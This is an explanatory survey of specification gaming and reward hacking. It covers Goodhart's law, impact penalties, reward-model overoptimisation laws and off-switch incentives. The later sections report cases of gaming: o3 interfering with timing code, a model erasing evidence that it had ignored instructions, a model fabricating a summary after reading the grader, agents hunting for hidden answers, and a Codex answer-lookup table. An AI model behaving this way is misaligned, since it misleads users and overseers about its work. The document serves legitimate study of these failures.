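Krakovna and colleagues write that they have no objective way to distinguish welcome solutions, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, from unwelcome ones, such as the flipped brick. Checking whether the system broke a rule is not enough, because a loophole can rely on an ordinary button, such as pause, or ordinary physics, such as falling. Checking whether it exploited a bug is not enough either, because people sometimes enjoy that. Murphy's program once made Mario bounce off an enemy above him, because the game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp. Murphy lists such tricks among the delights of watching the program play.

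A better test is to ask the people who set the task. A solution is a discovery if they would still use it for the purpose they had in mind after seeing exactly how it works, and a loophole if they would rather change the measure. Move 37 is a discovery, because AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win at Go and the rules of Go define winning. The Sims, Lenat and Feldt cases are loopholes, because Sims and Lenat changed their systems once they understood what was happening, and nobody would use Feldt's software to stop a real aircraft. The Tetris case is less clear, because Murphy seems to have enjoyed the pause at least as much as he would have enjoyed a good game.

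On this criterion, the same behaviour can be a discovery for one purpose and a loophole for another. Murphy's program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters, when things looked bad. It waited for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters, which was a good use of the pause. In another case, researchers preparing a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs had a computer search for the fastest way of walking with each possible amount of contact between each foot and the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a way for it to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as legitimate, which seems fair if the aim is to keep a damaged robot moving. If the robot had been carrying a camera on its back, its owners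 would have called the same behaviour a loophole.

The criterion also has to specify who is judging. In 1981 Lenat had Eurisko design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-war game with a rulebook of well over a hundred pages. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. Some of the fleet's features made sense only under the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat calls these finds "loopholes" and is content with them because the goal was to win the tournament. The organisers had wanted something more like a naval battle. They were chagrined and changed the rules, but Eurisko won again the next year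 with a different fleet. The first fleet counts as a discovery if Lenat is the judge and as a loophole if the organisers are, and the criterion doesn't specify whose judgment to use.

The criterion is also hard to apply when people only partly understand how a solution works. Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two sound-like signals apart, and the resulting circuit did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that one chip, including electromagnetic effects from parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Someone who had seen only the test results would have accepted the circuit, even though it was unsuitable for mass production. Lenat's 999-point rule also looked like the best in the program until he traced what it did. If a solution is too complicated for anyone to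 follow, people cannot apply the criterion at all.

Designers can't escape the problem by building the criterion into the system, because a program that could predict, for any solution, whether people would accept it after a full explanation would already have the intended goal as its specification. They can, however, check a solution against a second measure of the same goal. To exclude the flipped brick, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. This helps, though Krcah's toppling poles show that the second measure may have a loophole too.

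### Penalties for side effects

Side effects may have a more general remedy, because the same accidents are bad in most tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, and explained why the obvious versions fail. If the penalty grows with how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will try to prevent all change, including changes people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The size of the penalty also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. If the penalty is instead on the robot's power to affect things, the robot might smash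 a vase to get rid of its ability to smash it later.

Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed a more careful penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the present state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and asks which other states the agent could still bring about:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)).

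Here R(x, s) is between 0 and 1, and is higher the faster the agent could get from state x to state s. For simplicity, suppose R is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest, and the vase is intact in half of all states. Breaking the vase makes that half permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving a chair adds no penalty, because the robot can move it back. The formula works without a list of valuable objects.

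Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. Their method gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue. Before each action a, the program estimates how well the agent could still achieve each extra goal i afterwards, written Q(i, a), and compares this with doing nothing:

penalty = average over the extra goals i of |Q(i, a) − Q(i, nothing)|.

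Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This is meant to discourage it from acquiring power it does not need. The extra goals can be random and unrelated to what people value, because an action that destroys something tends to change how well the agent could achieve many goals at once.

Both methods worked in small test worlds. In a gridworld that Leike and colleagues designed to test for side effects, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route leaves it movable. Ordinary learning agents take the short route because the visible reward depends only on speed and arrival. Agents with either penalty take the longer one. Turner and others later tested attainable utility preservation in larger worlds based on the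 Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. The method reduced damage to existing patterns while the agent did its task.

Choosing the baseline for a side-effect penalty remains difficult. A robot might be rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. If the penalty compares the room with what would have happened without the robot, an intact vase counts as a deviation, because the vase would have broken. The robot may then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Designers can prevent this by comparing each action only with doing nothing from that moment on. However, unless the comparison includes each action's later effects, a robot that has left a tap running receives no penalty for the flood, because the flood would now happen even if the robot did nothing more.

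Another problem is scale. A program can work out which states the agent can reach in a small grid, but an office has too many states for that, so a practical version needs approximations. The designer also has to make the penalty large enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase, but not so large that the robot stands still.

Even an exact calculation would miss some harms, because these penalties measure lost or altered options and people also care about other things. Shredding a signed contract and shredding an advertisement are both irreversible, but losing the contract usually does more harm. A robot that hoovers all night leaves every option open but disturbs the neighbours. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and that a side effect everybody likes needs no penalty.

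Penalties on impact do not help against loopholes either. A cleaning robot that turns off its camera so that it sees no mess changes almost nothing in the room, so the penalty would, if anything, favour it over a robot that cleans.

### Penalising the loophole itself

A designer who knows the loophole can penalise it directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this with a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid. The robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum one patch at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, including those covered by a rug, up to a maximum of 24. The true score, which the robot never receives, counts the patches that reach the bin.

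Osei first ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor readings were nearly the same, at 24.0 for the program that covered dirt and 23.9 for the one that carried it to the bin, but their average true scores were 0 and 3.6. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's signal for 500 episodes on a single layout. It ended with a sensor reading of 23 and a true score of 0, having covered two patches and delivered none. For a second agent, Osei subtracted 2 points whenever it covered a patch, and 2 more if it finished an episode still carrying dirt. Covering a patch adds only 1 to the sensor's count, so the penalty outweighed the gain. This agent also reached 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

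Osei also proves a simple equation for this grid:

rise in the sensor's count = patches delivered + penalised acts.

Each patch that disappears from the sensor's view has gone to the bin, under a rug or into the robot's vacuum. If the designer ends every episode after K penalised acts, the true score can therefore never fall more than K below the rise in the sensor's count. This bound resembles Everitt and Hutter's, but it holds in every episode instead of on average. Osei did not train an agent under such a limit.

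The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score drifted back towards that of the first agent. So the penalty alone may not account for the improvement. The reported figures also do not quite agree. Osei writes that the second agent delivered all the dirt it picked up, but also reports one penalised act for it. Since the agent covered nothing, that act must have been ending the episode with dirt on board.

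The method also depends on knowing the loopholes beforehand. Osei built the rug into a world with six possible actions, and so knew what to penalise. The designer of a real cleaning robot would have to anticipate the rug and every other way to stop the sensor from detecting dirt.

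## Why stronger optimisation makes a flawed goal worse

A designer who cannot list every loophole cannot rely on the remaining ones being rare, because a stronger search is more likely to find them. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the score. A system that tries ten plans will almost certainly miss the flaw, while one that compares a hundred million plans under the same specification will almost certainly find it. The second system will then choose a plan that exploits the flaw over any plan that does the task as intended, because exploiting the flaw gives a higher score.

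People call this effect Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly a measure fails depends largely on the kind of error it contains.

### The best of a thousand options

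Suppose someone has to choose among 1,000 options and can see only a proxy score U for each. The score is the option's true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. U therefore has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top option scores about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41).

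Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that shows how much of this is real. With both means at zero, it reduces to

expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The true value and the error both have a variance of 1, so on average half of the 4.6 score, about 2.3, is real and the other half is luck. A score of 4.6 could also come from an option of average value with an error of 4.6, but the even split is about 200 times as likely, because under a bell curve one huge number is much rarer than two fairly large ones. The buyer gets half the value that the score indicated, which is still far better than picking at random, and searching through more options would help further.

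Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, X might always be at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x². The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically around 38, while hardly any option has a true value above 3. The optimiser therefore nearly always picks the option with the largest error, whose true value is on average close to that of an option picked at random.

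| Options to choose from | Average real gain, normal error | Average real gain, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With two options, the proxies are about equally useful, so a small trial would not reveal which one is going to fail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the real gain shrinks to nothing as the required score rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, the real gain grows without limit. The paper also examines two reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people prefer. Their scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, but Kwa and his colleagues doubted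 that the errors were independent of answer quality.

If the error is independent of the true value, picking the top scorer is never worse on average than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. A cleaning robot that spills coffee so that it can mop it up is an example of the strong form, because the spilling both earns points and does damage.

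### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The normal-distribution example shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A buyer can correct for it by expecting 2.3 instead of 4.6, but if all the scores are equally noisy, halving them doesn't change which option ranks first.

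In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not far outside it. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a language model optimised against it will ramble. The boat in CoastRunners is probably another example, since the game's score worked well enough for human players.

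Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Test scores reflect learning, but altering the scores does not teach students anything. This can happen even when the measure is not at an extreme value. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind.

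Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals, knows the measure and exploits it. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras. Security systems routinely face such opponents.

### Goals that omit something people value

A measure with no random error can still fail because it is incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with L features, and people want more of each one. The robot's score depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The features cannot all increase at once because they depend on a limited resource, such as money or attention.

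Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score includes only revenue and engagement, the system scores highest by raising each to about 7.1 and letting diversity and well-being fall to zero, which gives a total of about 14. In their simulation, the total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, whichever pair of features they put in the score.

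The loss is modest here because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that fully optimises an incomplete score will end up below any given value, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each feature brings diminishing returns and takes more and more resources to increase. The second is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. A better algorithm does not help, because the fault lies in the robot's goal.

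The proof assumes that features compete for the same resources, so it does not apply to an omitted feature that the robot has no reason to draw on. It also assumes that the score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can keep making people better off if, at regular intervals, people replace the score with one based on the features they care about most at that point. This result assumes that the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Wiener raised the same concern about machines outpacing people in 1960.

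### When a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe no matter how an agent optimises them. Their definition compares policies, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) is the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

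J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one.

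This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on average by both the proxy and the owner's measure. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though it is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. However, if the agent must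 choose from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, though the designer still has to find it.

Under this strict definition, a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no training process would ever find those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe under every kind of optimisation, but it does not show how much optimisation is safe for a given proxy.

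### Measuring where the gains stop

Gao and colleagues measured this in language models. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the large model's score, which they call the gold score, to check whether the answers were really improving.

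They tried two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different curve in each case:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model, and d is the distance from that model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers, and is zero if they are identical. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4. The constant α is the gain per unit of distance before over-optimisation reduces it, and β determines how fast that reduction grows. Gao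 and colleagues estimated both constants from the data, separately for each method.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the greatest improvement is 1, at a distance of 2, and at a distance of 4 the answers are no better than the starting model's. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold very close to the starting model, where it would give an infinite slope.

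Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues were surprised that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone would have slowed the gains without reversing them. None of their models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

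Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean formula. According to their theory, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

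√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller term, the improvement grows with √K, which is Gao's distance d. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing more to draw on, because the comparisons do not contain enough information about which answers are good.

In their experiments, the peak improvement closely followed √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. By this formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40 percent. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Because a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, again replaced people, neither set of experiments includes the errors people make when they judge answers.

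The evidence from programming agents is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the features the visible tests covered. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Letting them search for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. But more capable models had smaller gaps, so greater ability is not the same as greater pressure on the proxy. A capable model may also be better at working out what the tests are for. The gap is an imperfect measure of reward hacking, since an agent that honestly tries to combine the features and fails will also produce one.

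### Learning the goal from people

The main remedy researchers propose is to have the system learn the goal from people, instead of having designers write it down once and for all. With reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, designers can collect new human judgements as the system's behaviour changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

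Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted only in the situations they had in mind. If a designer was thinking only of grass and paths when writing a robot's reward, the lack of a penalty for lava is no evidence that lava is harmless. A cautious robot that encounters lava will therefore go round it.

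In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the inferred goal would end up wanting coffee for itself. It would also learn slowly, because people who are just making coffee do not stop to explain where the spare packets are. Russell therefore describes a two-player game, now often called an assistance game, in which both players receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions.

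The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the robot off if it isn't, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by letting the owner decide.

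A learned goal is still a proxy. The over-optimisation curves all come from learned goals, and Skalse and colleagues describe learned rewards as "almost certainly hackable". People can also reward the wrong thing. In one early experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because the human judges thought it was grasping the ball.

Even a small error in the reward a system learns can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which reaching the real goal gives the agent a large reward M but then sends it back to an ordinary state for a very long time. An intermediate state on the way to the goal is worth nothing. If the learned reward gives M/20 for each moment spent in that intermediate state, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. A human judge who likes to encourage progress could easily introduce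 such an error.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument, which covers any fixed reward for outcomes, learned or written. They prove that, under certain conditions, a reward that stays safe under a sufficiently capable agent has to contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome at all, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. If p is tiny, the designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes, since most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that this could mean millions or billions of terabytes.

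The weakest step is probably the assumption that people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of another. Somebody who dislikes one blackout, for example, will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that people value equally. They argue that there would still be an enormous number of groups, but they leave subtler regularities to later work.

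Assistance games avoid part of the objection, because the robot never treats its current estimate of the goal as final. But someone still has to specify which goals the robot considers possible and how it interprets human behaviour. If the real goal is not among those possibilities, the robot can become confident in a wrong one and no longer have a reason to leave the off switch alone. Russell claims provable benefits only for simple cases, under assumptions he calls reasonable "if not strictly true".

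### Optimising less

A flawed proxy can still be useful. The over-optimisation curves all rise before they fall, so a developer who stops early enough keeps the gain. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They prove that, however little designers can convey about what they want, optimising some proxy by some limited amount gives a better result than an agent could achieve with no information. The proof assumes that some of the policies the agent would choose between without that information turn out better than others.

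A quantiliser limits optimisation by picking at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the very best. In the heavy-tailed example, a random pick from the top tenth has a real value of about 0.7, compared with 0.08 for the top scorer among 1,000. When the proxy is good, however, the random pick does worse than the top scorer. With the normal error, its real value is about 1.2 instead of 2.3.

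A proxy can also be good enough without being perfect. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that much of the theory compares an agent with the best possible one, and so cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. They suggest comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened without it. A recommender that scores 14 out of a possible 20 is a success if the old one scored 12. When performance falls below that baseline, they measure how far the agent has undone what people had already built up, so a broken vase counts as harm but not as a catastrophe. Despite their discouraging theorem, Skalse and colleagues wrote that, up to 2022, reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

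The most common way to limit optimisation is to penalise the model's KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments this worked no better than stopping early. Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail altogether if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a model can then get an enormous average reward by occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score. It behaves normally the rest of the time, so it stays close to the starting model, and its answers are no better overall.

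Developers also have to decide when to stop optimising, and they can't tell from the proxy alone, because it keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. A rough guide from the theory of Aouad and colleagues is to let K grow in line with log M. Otherwise, developers need a second measure that the system is not optimising, such as hidden tests or occasional careful human review. This works as long as they use it sparingly. A team that tries fifty stopping points and keeps the one with the best hidden-test result has begun to optimise for the hidden tests too.

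## AI systems that understand the instruction and still depart from it

Most of the systems described so far could not have known what their designers wanted. The boat agent in CoastRunners, for example, had no concept of a race. This suggests an objection, which Pinker touched on in 2018, that a bad specification should cause problems only in systems too simple to recognize what was meant. On this view, an AI could do serious harm only if it were good at getting things done in a world full of people, which would require it to predict what people do and want. Such a system could also work out that someone who asks for a full cauldron does not want a flooded workshop, so it would not take the instruction literally.

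The usual reply accepts all of this except the conclusion. Rob Bensinger summed it up in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*. Suppose a program chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

expected score of a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o).

P is the program's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is the score its designer gave each outcome. A better understanding of people improves P, because people's reactions affect what happens, but it does not change U. If Mickey's broom understood him perfectly, it would predict his axe swings better, but its goal would stay the same. Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what a law was for and still help a client get around it.

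This reply shows that a system could know what people want and not act on it, but it assumes that someone writes U by hand, which nobody does for a language model. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that do what the request meant, so understanding the request helps a model get a higher reward. Someone who asks a current chatbot how to fill a cauldron is unlikely to get advice that floods the room, and to that extent Pinker was right. How often a model acts against an intention it can state in words remains an empirical question.

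### Asking the model afterwards

METR, the organisation that keeps the list of agent incidents, reported its tests of o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). This OpenAI reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on a larger and more varied set. METR suspected the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one run, where the task was to make a program faster, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the grader had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

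METR then asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when someone pointed to it. They are weaker evidence about what happened during the task, because a question like METR's hints that something is wrong. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an internal OpenAI model in METR's 2026 testing had instructions to use particular software for a task, but it did the task another way and added code to erase the evidence. This case is harder to explain as an oversight, because an agent that had missed the instruction would have had no reason to hide what it had done.

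### Eight opportunities to cheat

METR's figures come mostly from programming and depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces a wider set of tests, five of which involve no programming. The paper counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it.

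| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Give each customer a link for rating the service | Leaving the link out more often for angry customers |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding a suggestion to replace the email assistant, but not one to replace a different tool |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
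| Data entry | Answer several tasks, one of which is an empty file | Inventing an answer for the empty file |
| Programming (easy and hard versions) | Write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Quiz | Answer a factual question | Choosing a wrong answer because the prompt says it will score best |
| Choice of action | Pick one of two actions | Picking the bad one because it earns more reward |

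In the customer service and email settings, the researchers measured the difference between two conditions, since a model might omit a link for reasons other than gaming. They tested leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly released in 2025. Every model gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so the most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so the least.

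Even the models with low rates produced clear cases. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary, which the user obviously did not want.

The programming settings are more debatable. A user who supplies tests, one of which is wrong, and asks for code that passes them has arguably asked for code that passes the wrong one too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they did not notice, but they point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate, so a model could evidently work out what to do.

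### Harder and longer tasks

Models seem to game tasks more when doing them honestly is difficult. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the programming toolkit LLVM. Each task asked for a change that the project's developers had later made. Gui removed the later versions from the project's history, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. Nine models attempted each task three times, for a total of 540 runs.

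Nearly every model searched for an answer, although none was available. Typically a model began honestly, got stuck and then searched the project's history for the developers' later fix. If that failed, it might search the raw storage underneath the history and then the rest of the disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that people who build such tests often copy a whole project, so the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. When every attempt failed, it worked out the fix itself.

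No model searched for the answer on two of the easier tasks, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a file-type label. More models tended to search on tasks that models solved only some of the time, though twenty tasks are too few to measure this pattern well. The models also differed widely. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer in nine, while the most suspicious thing Kimi K2.7 did was check which software packages were installed, as an ordinary engineer would for that task.

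It is less clear whose intention the models violated. Someone who wanted a bug in Linux fixed would usually be pleased if an agent found the official fix, but Gui wanted to know whether the models could work out a fix themselves. The US standards agency NIST defines cheating in tests by the evaluator's intention, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This definition suits the purpose of Hamin and Edelman, who wrote NIST's guidance and are concerned with whether test results are meaningful. However, a high rate of cheating in this sense is only partial evidence that models knowingly act against their users.

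Long tasks bring a related problem. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests. The agents were told in the specification that each program's features would have to work together. The gap between the two sets of results grew with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, though, so a long program can still have a small gap.

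In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected the table because its visible score was higher.

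Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the parts did not fit together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, so most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench provides little evidence about agents that understand an instruction and disregard it.

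The difference between hard and impossible tasks may also explain why findings about more capable models appear to conflict. SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models. But NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common programming tests, found that more capable models cheated more often, some of them in most cases. A more capable model can more often complete a hard task honestly, but when the task is impossible, extra ability can only help it find a way to cheat.

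### More reasoning and more training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models with small and large reasoning budgets, and all six gamed their tasks more often with the larger one. If carelessness caused the gaming, more reasoning should have reduced it. However, the effect of the larger budget was weak. For three of the models the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a large budget, so gaming does not consistently increase with reasoning.

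Training had a clearer effect. The same researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. A 170 percent increase would turn a rate of 10 percent into 27 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in settings without programming and 301 percent, or roughly fourfold, in settings with it. Many of the training tasks also involved programming.

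Part of this increase probably comes from greater skill. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it. The increase was smallest in one pair because the first model in that pair had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

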